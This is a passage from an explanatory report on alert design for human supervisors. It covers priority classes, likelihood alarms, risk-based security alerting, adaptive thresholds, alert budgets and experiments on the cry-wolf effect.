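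If all the alerts are already waiting and some order can meet every deadline, handling them from earliest deadline to latest will also meet every deadline. An order that works may still put one alert directly before another that is due sooner. If the two are swapped, the alert due sooner finishes earlier than before. The other finishes when the alert due sooner used to, and since that time met the earlier deadline, it also meets the later one. Repeating such swaps produces deadline order without making any alert late.

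If A is instead due in 4.5 minutes, no order can save both A and B, because together they need five minutes and B is also due by then. Deadline order still puts B first, so A finishes half a minute late and the loss is 100. Taking the most severe alert first saves A and C and misses only B, which reduces the loss to 40.

Deadlines therefore matter most when there is time to handle every alert. In a flood there usually isn't, and the harm from missing each alert matters more. A computer could combine the two by working in deadline order and, whenever an alert would finish late, dropping the alert scheduled up to that point that would do the least harm if missed. This gives the best result in both versions of the example, but not with every set of alerts, because dropping a low-harm alert may free too little time.

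The costs also apply only if the alerts are true. If only one in five alerts like A is true, missing such an alert costs 20 on average. With A due in 4.5 minutes and B certain to be true, the supervisor should then respond to B and miss A. A good order thus depends on the consequence of a miss, the time available, the likelihood that the alert is true and how long the response takes. Supervisors seldom know how long a response will take before they start, and new alerts keep joining the queue.

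### Priority classes

During rationalization, the team at a process plant assigns each alert to one of a few priority classes, based on the consequence and the time available. An illustrative scheme follows.

| Time to respond | Minor consequence | Major consequence | Severe consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes or more | Low | Low | Medium |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 5 minutes | Medium | High | High |

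If alert A is severe, B major and C minor, A and B are both labeled high and C is labeled low. The supervisor knows to leave C until later but still has to make the difficult choice between A and B. A plant that has rationalized its alerts has most of the information needed to rank them more finely, but a class label omits much of it.

The usual target is for about 80% of alerts to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* quotes this target from the 2013 edition of the EEMUA guide, which also allows about 20 critical alerts in total. The guide's limits are fewer than 5 high-priority alerts per shift, 2 medium per hour and 10 low per hour. Over an eight-hour shift, these come to 5, 16 and 80 alerts, which almost exactly matches the target split. Their total of 101 is about two alerts per ten minutes,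 twice the target average, so a plant should stay well below all three limits.

According to exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, engineers often ask whether the percentages apply to the alerts configured in the control system or to those the supervisor receives. The two can differ greatly, since one chattering high-priority alert can fill the list even if only 5% of configured alerts are high priority. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* applies the target to alerts received and recommends that a plant take action when more than 15% of them are high priority or fewer than 50% are low priority.

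### When too many alerts are high

Many plants are far from the target. Foord describes a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 configured alerts, 3,000 of them in the top class. Its supervisors said the priorities didn't help them decide which alert to answer first. On a North Sea oil platform, 41% of 2,837 alerts were emergency or high priority. Including another 1,941 fire and gas alerts, which ranked just below the emergencies, raises the share to 65%. Even with two supervisors sharing the 189 emergency alerts, each had almost five times the recommended 20.

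In a University of Southern Queensland dissertation, Hills compared alert data from two companies with the standards and found that high-priority alerts averaged five to six times their recommended share. With a limit of 5%, that would be 25% to 30% of alerts.

Such priority inflation defeats the purpose of ranking. Answering an alert takes an estimated 49 seconds, based on recordings of simulated emergencies. At that rate, a supervisor facing a flood of 100 alerts can answer the high-priority ones in about four minutes if they make up 5% of the total, but needs about 41 minutes if they make up half.

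Bransby and Jenkinson's study opens with a fictional accident, which Foord reprints, that shows how this can go wrong. Alerts arrive at more than 30 a minute for 20 minutes while the supervisor, Reg, tries to save a failing plant. When he finally opens the list, it has eight pages, and over half of the alerts are high priority. He overlooks an alert for a high level in a surge tank, halfway down the fifth page, and a gas release follows. Bransby and Jenkinson invented the people and the plant but based Reg's use of the alerts on real events.

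Priority inflation probably has the same cause as low thresholds. A team judges alerts one at a time, and an engineer who ranks an alert too low risks more blame than one who ranks it too high. Supporters of ranking reply that plants should limit how many alerts go in the top class. Foord points to nuclear submarines, which have only about 30 "alarms", all for faults that could kill someone or sink the vessel. Their systems class thousands of other deviations as "warnings".

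Limiting the share of alerts that can have top priority makes the team compare alerts with one another instead of judging each one separately. But the right share depends on the plant. If 10% of its alerts warn of severe consequences and leave little time to respond, a strict 5% limit will put half of those alerts in too low a class.

### Likelihood alarms

Priority classes usually don't show how likely an alert is to be true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 to convey this likelihood. The simplest kind gives a "possible" alert when the evidence passes a lower threshold and a "probable" alert when it passes a higher one.

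In the worked example with 10 real events in 1,000 cases, the two thresholds could be 1.0 and 1.8. The upper grade would have about 6 true alerts and 36 false alarms, a PPV of 14%. The lower grade would have two or three true alerts and about 121 false alarms, a PPV of 2%. The supervisor who needed a PPV above 9% had to ignore all 165 alerts with a single threshold of 1.0, but with two grades can act on the 41 or so in the upper grade and ignore the rest. Another supervisor, for whom a miss is sixty times as bad as a needless response, should act on both grades.

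Calling the upper grade "probable" would be misleading here, since 86% of its alerts are false. For most of them to be true, the higher threshold would have to be about 3.0, and the upper grade would then contain fewer than two of the ten real events. When real events are rare, a grade can't be believable and also catch most of them unless the system gets better at distinguishing real events from non-events.

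Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), tested the idea with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated and sent orders for chemicals while an automated system inspected a container of the finished product every eight seconds. They could repair any container they thought was faulty. Half of them saw only red alerts, while the other half saw amber for "possibly" faulty containers and red for all other alerts. Both systems flagged the same 68 of 100 containers, and about 43% of those alerts were true. In the graded system, 88% of the 16 red alerts and 29% of the 52 amber alerts were true.

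Participants with one kind of alert responded to roughly 70% of alerts. Those with two kinds responded to 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders. Grading did not stop people from ignoring alerts, but it meant that they mostly ignored false ones.

Some participants could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. With one kind of alert, they checked the picture for 92% of alerts before acting. With two kinds, they checked it for 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones, and acted on the other red alerts immediately. Grading still left them more time for orders, but it no longer reduced wrong decisions because checking had removed most of the uncertainty.

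An unnecessary check can seriously delay the response to an emergency. During the first Channel Tunnel fire, in 1996, the procedure began with confirming that the alert was not false. Foord reports that this contributed to a significant delay before the train driver learned of the fire, and the inquiry recommended removing the step. If an upper grade reliably marked alerts backed by strong evidence, procedures could skip the check for those alerts.

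The scoring limits what the experiment can prove about safety. Participants lost two points for a needless repair and two for a missed fault, so C equals G in the earlier formula, and acting on an alert improves the expected score only if the PPV is above 50%. Ignoring amber alerts was therefore the right choice under this scoring. If a miss were ten times as bad as a needless response, the threshold would be 9%, and ignoring alerts that were true 29% of the time would be a serious mistake.

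Later experiments in the same simulated plant suggest that some of the benefit comes from the higher threshold and little from the extra grades. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested one, two and three kinds of alert on 44 students. Wrong decisions fell with each added kind, but only because the students made fewer needless repairs; they missed as many faults as before. With three kinds of alert, the students in effect applied a single, higher threshold, responding to all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and 1 of the 34 yellow ones.

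*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) tested this explanation by adding a system whose only threshold was the level at which the students had chosen to act. It beat both graded systems. It failed to flag about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, but people acted on every alert it gave, so they missed fewer faults than people using the more sensitive systems did. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots had also gained nothing from a third alert level.

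This supports having fewer alerts more than it supports grading them. Zirk and colleagues still recommend three kinds of alert as a compromise, because few designers will risk being blamed for a system that stays silent during a real event. But 30% of the containers in these experiments were faulty, and participants in the last two experiments could not check an alert. A weak alert may still be worth showing as a prompt to check where real events are rare and the supervisor is able to do so.

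### Risk-based alerting

In computer security, a single suspicious event is often too weak as evidence to justify an alert of any grade. Analysts in a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's network for attacks, face thousands of them. Risk-based alerting, which practitioners first proposed in 2018, adds up the evidence from several events before alerting an analyst.

1. Detection rules record suspicious events without alerting anyone.
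2. Each event receives a risk score. It may be higher for an important machine, such as the server that controls logins.
3. The system adds up the scores for each machine or user over a period such as a day.
4. The analyst receives an alert when the total crosses a threshold.

Suppose a PDF reader crashes on a computer (20 points), someone creates a new user account there (30) and the computer then sends out an unusual amount of data (40). Each event has many innocent explanations. If all three happen within a day, the total of 90 crosses a threshold of 80, and the analyst gets an alert about a possible infection and data theft.

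Summing evidence from several measures can improve discrimination as well as the order of alerts. If three independent measures each have a d′ of 1 and an attack affects all of them, their sum has a d′ of √3, or about 1.7. The gain is smaller if the measures tend to be wrong together.

Companies have reported large improvements, including one that cut its alerts by 80%. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues call such reports anecdotal in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (September 2026), which presents the first systematic test. They replaced the fixed threshold with a ranked list that analysts work down until their time runs out, so they could measure how well the list was ordered for teams of any size.

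Uetz and colleagues drew five assumptions about what marks a real attack partly from practitioners' rules, and turned each into a score between 0 and 1:

- The detection rule that fired has a high severity level.
- Many alerts affect the same machine within a short time.
- Different types of alert affect the same machine.
- The type of alert is rare.
- The alert does not recur at regular intervals, as those from scheduled tasks do.

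The researchers tested the scores on eight sets of alerts labeled true or false. One set came from 44 servers at a real company, where they staged an attack during normal work. The other seven came from test networks with simulated users. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 if the order is random and 1 if it is perfect.

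Ranking by severity level alone averaged 0.72 and was close to chance on three of the eight sets, including the real company's. The best single score was the variety of alert types within an hour, at 0.87. Rarity and irregular timing were not significantly better than chance. A weighted average of all five scores, with variety weighted most heavily, reached 0.92. The researchers chose the weights for each set using only the other seven, so the result is a fair estimate of performance on new data.

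The choice of ranking can make a large practical difference. One set had 44 true alerts among 9,186. An analyst with time for only the top 10% would have seen 43 of them with the combined ranking and about 29 with the severity ranking. In another set, with 51 true alerts among 1,819, the analyst would have seen 50 with the combined ranking and about 8 with the severity ranking. But about 95% of the alerts in the top 10% of the first set were false. That set covered almost four days, so the analyst would still have had to review about 240 alerts a day.

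Timing is a more serious limit for other kinds of supervisor. The 0.92 average comes from scores that use events both before and after each alert, so the rank arrives half an hour late if the period is an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier events, the average fell to 0.75, hardly better than severity alone. An analyst looking for an attack that unfolds over days can often wait half an hour, but a nurse or a remote driver can't.

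Adding up evidence also suits dangers that leave several traces. A cardiac arrest or a car stopped on a railway crossing may produce only one alert, and a score that rewards variety would rank it low. Attackers could exploit the method by spacing out their steps or setting off unrelated alerts as a distraction, though Uetz and colleagues argue that a single step often triggers several rules. No analysts took part in the test, so the method's effect on alert fatigue is still unknown.

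### Alerts that nobody reaches

A supervisor who always takes the highest priority first may never get to the lowest. Suppose a plant is at the EEMUA guide's limits of 5 high, 16 medium and 80 low alerts in an eight-hour shift. If each high or medium alert takes ten minutes, the average on which the target of one alert per ten minutes is based, those alerts fill three and a half hours. The supervisor can then answer all the low alerts only if they take less than about three and a half minutes each. In a flood of alerts, there may be no time for any of them.

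Some of those alerts are early signs of something worse. A common remedy in computing is to raise a task's rank the longer it waits. Deadline order has a similar effect, because a waiting alert eventually comes before newer ones that are due later. Both methods take time away from more severe alerts, as the three-alert example showed when A was due in 4.5 minutes.

Advocates of few alerts reply that ranking doesn't give operators more time, so a plant should delete alerts that can go unanswered without harm and add staff or an automatic response for the rest. Ranking does at least show a team which alerts it is leaving unanswered. In the two security examples, an analyst who stopped after the top-ranked tenth would have missed one true alert in each set.

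The time saved also depends on whether supervisors trust the ranking. Uetz and colleagues warn that analysts who distrust it may keep checking low-priority alerts. They suggest showing the separate scores behind each rank and letting analysts switch between risk order and time order.

### Ranks that go out of date

A team that assigns alert priorities during a review has to assume what state the plant will be in when each alert occurs. Suppose a cooling pump has a spare that starts automatically. The first pump's failure would have minor consequences, so the team gives its alert a low priority. If the spare is out for repair, the same failure could overheat a reactor within minutes, but the alert still appears as low priority. Such mistakes are more likely during upsets because several things have failed at once.

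The alternative is to calculate the rank from the current situation. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for remote operators of driverless cars. Each car sends a compact description of the road, the objects around it and its planned path. A language model then writes a short explanation for the operator and gives the plan an urgency score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. Operators can turn to the car with the highest score first.

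Real failures are scarce, so Peng and colleagues made artificial ones by replacing a human driver's path with a different kind of maneuver, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. People checked the scores used for training. The system reduced the "intervention failure rate" by 19.9% compared with a general model that received the same scene as text, and took 4.4 seconds on average to respond.

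Such a score can change with the traffic, but it depends on what the car's sensors detect. If rain or dirt hides a pedestrian from them, the car's plan may look safe and the car may drop to the bottom of the list. The score also separates cars poorly when they all have the same problem. If fifty cars stop safely at a flooded road, most will score about 5, and the operator will need some other reason to choose among them, such as which car is blocking an ambulance.

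## The case for changing alert settings with risk and workload

One view is that the alert threshold should change, because no single setting suits every supervisor and every condition. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the hypothetical example of collision warnings for drivers. Expert drivers may do best with few warnings in dry weather, because they see most dangers themselves, but may need more in wet weather, when they see less. Novices may instead need fewer warnings in wet weather, since braking suddenly at a false alarm is more dangerous on a slippery road.

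In one experiment, 47 people corrected spelling mistakes with a simulated spell-checker that sometimes flagged correct words and missed wrong ones. The better alert threshold depended on the person's ability and the difficulty of the passage. On the easier passages, more able participants made 30% fewer errors with the more sensitive setting. The effect will differ in other systems, but it was large enough here that a single setting for everyone would have served some people badly.

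### Calculating the best threshold

Botzer and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold. It is the full version of the earlier one that used G and C:

β* = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (value of correct rejection − value of false alarm) ÷ (value of hit − value of miss)

- β* is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at the best threshold. If β* is 5, the system should issue an alert only when the evidence is at least five times as likely to come from a real event as from a harmless case.
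- p is the base rate, so (1 − p) ÷ p is the number of harmless cases for each real event.
- The difference between a correct rejection and a false alarm is what a needless alert costs (C).
- The difference between a hit and a miss is what catching a real event gains (G).

If the two curves have the same width, the threshold on the evidence line is

threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(β*) ÷ d′

Suppose d′ is still 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. We can assign a value of 0 to correct rejections and hits, −1 to false alarms and −20 to misses. With a base rate of 1%, β* is 99 × 1/20, or about 5, and the best threshold is about 1.8.

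Botzer and colleagues also describe simpler rules that use only part of the formula, but these work poorly here. A rule that leaves out the costs puts the threshold at 3.3, and at that setting the system detects about one of the ten real events. A rule that leaves out the base rate puts the threshold at −0.5, at which the supervisor receives about 694 alerts.

### When risk and workload conflict

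If real events rise from 1% to 10% of cases, as in the earlier surge, β* falls to 9 × 1/20, or 0.45, and the best threshold falls from about 1.8 to 0.6. Alerts per 1,000 cases rise from about 41 to 339. Spread over an eight-hour shift, that is one alert every 85 seconds instead of every 12 minutes.

The lower threshold would be well worth using if the supervisor could respond to every alert. Counting each false alarm as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 20, the total loss during the surge is about 874 at the old threshold and 408 at the new one. But few supervisors could keep up with an alert every 85 seconds, so the higher workload is a reason to send fewer alerts even though the higher risk is a reason to send more.

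The noisy shift described earlier creates no such conflict, because the best threshold rises to about 2.3, which also reduces the workload. But if software misclassified the noise as real events and lowered the threshold to 0.6, the supervisor would receive about 465 alerts, only 9 of them true.

A busy supervisor may raise the threshold without touching the system, by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who review work drafted by AI, such as computer code or legal files. In the model, a reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

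θ ÷ (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of the delay that extra review time causes for the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes.

In one illustration, κ and K are both 2. When risky drafts become more common, θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the error probability above which a draft gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 50% chance of an error would get about 46 minutes of checking before the change and 13 after. The reviewer checks less closely when errors are more common, even though the model includes no fatigue or bias. This happens because time spent on one draft delays all the others, and urging reviewers to take more care would not change that.

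### A supervisor with time for 100 alerts

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases are real events and the supervisor can handle 100 alerts in the shift, or about one every five minutes.

| Threshold and order | Alerts issued | Alerts handled | Real events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 90 | 90 | 58 |
| 0.6, in no order | 339 | 100 | 27 |
| 0.6, ranked by score | 339 | 100 | 61 |

At a threshold of 1.8, the supervisor has time for every alert. At 0.6, the system detects about 92 of the events, but the supervisor reaches fewer than a third of the alerts and finds 27 events. If the alerts are not ranked, following the formula more than halves the number of events the supervisor finds.

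If the system puts the cases with the strongest evidence first, the supervisor finds 61. Sorting them this way has the same effect as a threshold of about 1.72, which 100 cases exceed. Any lower threshold gives the same result, because the supervisor runs out of time before reaching the extra alerts.

When time is short, the case for sensitive alerts therefore depends on how well the system can rank them. If it ranks them poorly, the case for sending few alerts is strongest. But supervisors would find only three more events with ranking than by leaving the threshold at 1.8. Extra staff would help far more, because with time to check 200 alerts, supervisors would find about 81 events using the ranked list.

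The formula can also account for the supervisor's limited time. In a surge, handling a false alarm wastes effort and leaves another alert unanswered. If a false alarm is treated as nearly half as bad as a miss, instead of a twentieth as bad, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.72. Much of the conflict between risk and workload is therefore about how much a minute of the supervisor's time is worth.

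All these results assume that a higher score still means a greater chance of a real event. Suppose that dirty sensors give 100 harmless cases the highest scores. A supervisor working down the ranked list would then find no real events, but would still find about 22 by taking the alerts in random order.

Scores can also be less useful in one place than another. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. When it could flag only 10% of patients, it caught 52% of the deaths in one hospital database and 34% in another. To catch 90% of the deaths, it had to flag 37% of patients in the first database and 75% in the second. Two hospitals with the same limit on alerts could therefore miss different shares of deaths.

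### Settings that the supervisor changes

Many patient monitors let staff change the thresholds. Gadala and colleagues also mention a breast-cancer detection system from Hologic that offers nine combinations of settings. A system's user often knows things that its manufacturer could not. For example, smaller children normally have faster heart rates. Botzer and colleagues therefore warn that using one threshold for a whole children's intensive care unit may cause too many alerts for some patients.

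Letting supervisors adjust the threshold helps only if they can do it well, and experiments suggest that people often choose poor settings. Meyer and Sheridan, in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users need relevant information as well as control. Changing a setting also takes time, which a supervisor facing a flood of alerts does not have. Gadala and colleagues add that adjustable thresholds let an organization pass some of the responsibility for failures to its users.

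### Settings that the organization changes

An organization can compare several thresholds before anyone has to respond to the alerts. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a program that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the share of alerts that are correct (PPV) and the share of events caught at each threshold. The team then chooses a threshold whose alerts it has the staff to handle.

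Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose that hospitals first set an "alert budget" and then choose a threshold that fits it. In their example, a model scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day. If the staff will accept two alerts a day, the model can flag at most 2 of the 120 scores, or 1.7%. If they also want at least one alert in three to be useful, the PPV must be at least 33%. A model that cannot meet both limits is not ready for use in that unit. Martin-Loeches and Cai expect the budget to differ between units and change with experience, because it depends on staffing, other work and the harm from a miss.

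The US health care group Kaiser Permanente combined an alert threshold with a staffing plan. According to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, its system for detecting patients at risk of getting worse issued only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day. Specially trained nurses reviewed the patients remotely, and fewer of the at-risk patients died within 30 days. The nurses were part of the change, so the threshold alone does not explain the improvement.

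*Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital in Rotterdam used its own workload records to examine its alert thresholds. The study covered 174 patients who measured their blood pressure at home. In a year, nurses handled 3,646 alerts, which they grouped into 2,101 tasks. In 77% of these tasks, the nurse only did paperwork.

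The researchers then calculated that raising the thresholds by 10 mmHg for systolic pressure and 5 mmHg for diastolic pressure would have cut the number of these alerts by about half, saving the nurses almost 100 hours a year. They assumed that alerts leading only to paperwork had no medical value, and the hospital had not yet tried the new thresholds on patients. Since 15% of the patients caused more than half of the alerts that nurses handled, changing the settings for those patients alone might save much of that time.

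Averages can hide peaks in fraud detection, as they do in process plants. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examined how many transactions automated fraud checks would send to human reviewers. In one dataset, the average was 46%, below a limit of 50%, but reviews exceeded that limit in 41% of the periods tested.

A team can also change its staffing instead of the alert threshold. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) forecasts busy periods from the pattern of network-intrusion alerts, so that a security team can bring in more analysts. Many designers of security tools have not considered staff time. In *After the Breach* (2024), 5 of 11 systems for investigating attacks ranked their alerts, but only 1 took the analyst's time into account.

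Organizations also change settings in emergencies. The robotaxi company Waymo changed its settings for regional blackouts after San Francisco lost power in December 2025. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, which was an extreme case because a paused system cannot warn of any cases of sepsis. Wong and colleagues still think hospitals have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly.

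### Settings that software changes

Software can adjust a threshold continuously, without taking up the supervisor's time. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017), a person sets the highest acceptable average alert rate, and the software moves the threshold to stay below it. In a test on 2,492 detectors monitoring a computer network, with a limit of one alert a minute, the moving threshold produced 0.43 alerts a minute, compared with 0.64 for a fixed threshold calculated from the same limit. But the moving threshold caught a smaller share of the real events. The limit applied only to the average, and the analyst still received nearly 50 alerts when an attack began.

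Software can also adjust its settings to each patient's condition. The Rotterdam program starts patients with very high blood pressure on a target of 180/110 and automatically lowers it in steps to 140/90 as their treatment works. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* simulated six more complicated alternatives to ordinary thresholds on records of hospital patients. Used alone, each alternative improved overall performance very little or made it worse, but some combinations caught more complications with few extra alerts.

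Like automatic suppression, a moving threshold can leave supervisors unsure why they are seeing few or no alerts. The same uncertainty can arise even with ordinary alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day and went back to inspecting the data by hand. On days with few alerts, they could not tell whether there were few public health problems or the system was badly adjusted. The developers also found no alerting method that kept up with changes in the data without constant retuning.

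Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend suspending alerts when scores shift across a whole unit but the number of real events stays the same. This would stop a flood of false alarms, but staff would have to find real events without the system's help.

Some software adjusts alerts to the supervisor's state instead of the danger. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), from the European body that rates car safety, rewards cars that react to a distracted or impaired driver. The collision warning or automatic braking must start at least 200 milliseconds earlier than for an attentive driver, a time in which a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 18 feet. For attentive drivers, the car makes its lane warnings less sensitive and may silence them, and the driver cannot manually restore the normal settings. The risk and the driver's condition both favor alerting a distracted driver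 earlier, because that driver needs more time to react and usually has no other alerts waiting.

Claude Code, a coding tool made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for human approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see many such requests stop paying close attention to them. In August 2026, the company made automatic review the default for several types of account, so software now decides on routine requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of requests and that automatic review did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

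Few designs treat risk and workload as separate quantities. In *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose one for submarines, where a sailor who helps run the combat system would also watch for attacks on the computer network. Software would estimate the sailor's workload from data that the submarine already records. It would rate the workload as high if, for example, there were more than 15 nearby vessels or other contacts, or three or more maneuvers in an hour. It would estimate the risk of a cyberattack separately, mainly from whether the submarine's outside communications were active.

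During routine communications, workload is low and risk is high, so the software would lower its alert threshold. It would hold back minor alerts while the crew is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, because workload is then high and risk is low. The software would record every alert it handled itself and regularly make the sailor review a sample, to discourage blind trust. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the submarine's data can predict how well a sailor reviews alerts.

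The design is least settled for times when workload and risk are both high. The software's response would then depend on how important the alert is and whether the crew can pass it to experts on shore. A submarine crew can't do that while deep underwater or keeping radio silence, so the software must either interrupt the busy sailor or hold back an alert that may be true.

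## Whether false alarms do more harm than missed events

A miss usually does more direct harm than a false alarm, but both errors also change what supervisors do next. After many false alarms, people may answer true alerts late or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If the system often misses events, they may keep checking units that have raised no alert and neglect their other work.

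In the worked example, the sensitive setting of 1.0 loses its advantage over 1.8 if the cry-wolf effect makes the supervisor answer fewer than about 69% of the true alerts they would otherwise answer.

### How often people answer doubtful alerts

Manzey and colleagues describe two early experiments, both from 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton used alerts that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants showed probability matching, answering about the same share of alerts as were true. Only about 10% used the simpler strategy of answering every alert when 75% were true or none when 25% were.

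Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alerts are true. If 75% of alerts are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Matching would also work badly in the worked example. The PPV is 5% at the sensitive setting and 14% at the higher one, so a supervisor who matched their response rate to the PPV would respond to about 0.4 and 0.8 real events per shift, respectively. The higher threshold would do better, but the supervisor would miss nearly all real events at both.

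Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs in four experiments with 256 people. Participants did the same kind of ordering and container inspection tasks as in the tests of graded alerts. In every condition, the automated system flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, which produced PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They also told participants how many correct and false outputs to expect.

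The 56 students in the first experiment could only act on an alert or ignore it. By the second half, students whose alerts had a PPV of 10% answered about 16% of them, while those whose alerts had a PPV of 70% or 90% answered almost all of them. At a PPV of 50% or below, the average response rates resembled probability matching, but individuals varied widely. Of the 35 people in these conditions, 16 ignored more than nine alerts in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. An average response rate of 50% could therefore mean that everyone ignores half the alerts or that half the staff ignore all of them.

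As in the tests of graded alerts, the scoring treated misses and false alarms as equally bad, so ignoring most alerts was sensible. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend firm orders to respond to every alert that nobody can check, as airlines already require of pilots for collision-avoidance alerts.

### What changes when people can check

In the other three experiments, participants could look at data that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. The table gives the most common response to an alert in each experiment.

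| Experiment | People | Time to check | Other tasks | When 10% of alerts were true | When 70% were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignore | Act at once |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Check | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Check | Check |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | Act at once |

The second experiment almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Participants checked almost all the alerts that were 90% likely to be false (a PPV of 10%), although Manzey and colleagues had expected them to ignore these alerts. Nobody ignored more than 90% of them. Participants made the right decision on 98% of these alerts, but on only 82% when the PPV was 70%, because they trusted those alerts enough to act on some without checking.

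Participants were thus willing to accept a 10% chance of a needless repair but not a 10% chance of ignoring a fault, although both errors carried a two-point penalty. They may have considered misses worse because they were playing the part of plant operators. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following a system than one made by ignoring it.

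The checks took time away from the other task. In the three conditions where at most half the alerts were true, participants placed about 61 correct orders in each half of the experiment, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. False alarms caused this loss even though participants made few wrong decisions.

Nearly doubling the time per check reduced checking only slightly, but adding another task reduced it much more. With the extra task, participants ignored most alerts when the PPV was 10%, and 3 of the 12 people in that condition ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 30%, they still checked most often. High workload therefore produced a cry-wolf effect at the lowest PPV, the one closest to the 5% in the worked example, but not at every PPV.

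A sensitive setting may therefore work well for a supervisor who can check an alert in seconds and has little else to do. When checking is impossible or the supervisor is busy, people's response to poor alerts can easily fall below the 69% limit. The participants were students looking for artificial faults, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Misses did harm too. In the second experiment, participants checked none of the quiet containers when the NPV was 98%, but about 40% of them when it was 93%. That drop in NPV meant the system missed three or four faults in every 100 containers instead of about one. In the busier fourth experiment, the same drop raised checks of quiet containers to only about 9%, so people relied more on silence when they were busy.

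Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, also found no cry-wolf effect when alerts were easy to check. Sixty students controlled a simulated mining drill and could open a second window to see whether a cart was full. The four alert systems were equally sensitive (d′ = 2.32), but their thresholds differed, so false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 15%. Students responded to about 97% of alerts under every system.

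The rewards explain much of this. Students earned 3 points for each second of drilling and 100 points for responding to a full cart. A student who looked away for five seconds therefore gave up 15 points, which was worthwhile if the chance of a full cart was above 15%. In every condition, more than half of the alerts were true.

### Two experiments with opposite results

The best-known evidence that false alarms do more harm comes from *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), which appeared in a journal the following year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's needle left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. One group had no alerts, another had perfect alerts, and the other two had alert systems that were right in 60%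 of cases. All of one system's errors were false alarms, and all of the other's were misses.

Students with the false-alarm-prone system distinguished failures from normal readings less well than students with the miss-prone system (d′ of 2.04 compared with 2.61). They also took more than twice as long to respond to a failure, averaging 1.9 seconds compared with 0.9. Students without any alerts did better than the false-alarm group on both measures.

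False alarms also weakened reliance. Before any alert sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone system kept the ball on target less well than those with perfect alerts, apparently because they were watching the gauge even though their system never missed a failure. Misses had no measurable effect on how quickly students responded to alerts. Ball tracking did not differ significantly between the two faulty systems, so the experiment does not show that false alarms harmed it more than misses did.

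The reported response rates imply that students with the false-alarm-prone system caught about 93% of failures and wrongly reported a failure in about 30% of normal cases, compared with 96% and 18% for students with the miss-prone system. False alarms therefore led mainly to slower and needless responses, and to only slightly more missed failures. Where responding to a false alarm does little harm, this result is less worrying than the comparison of d′ suggests.

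Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their student pilots steered while watching a traffic display for possible collisions, 12 with a balanced alert system and 12 with a more sensitive one. The pilots with the more sensitive system had about 11% less steering error and identified conflicts far better (d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89).

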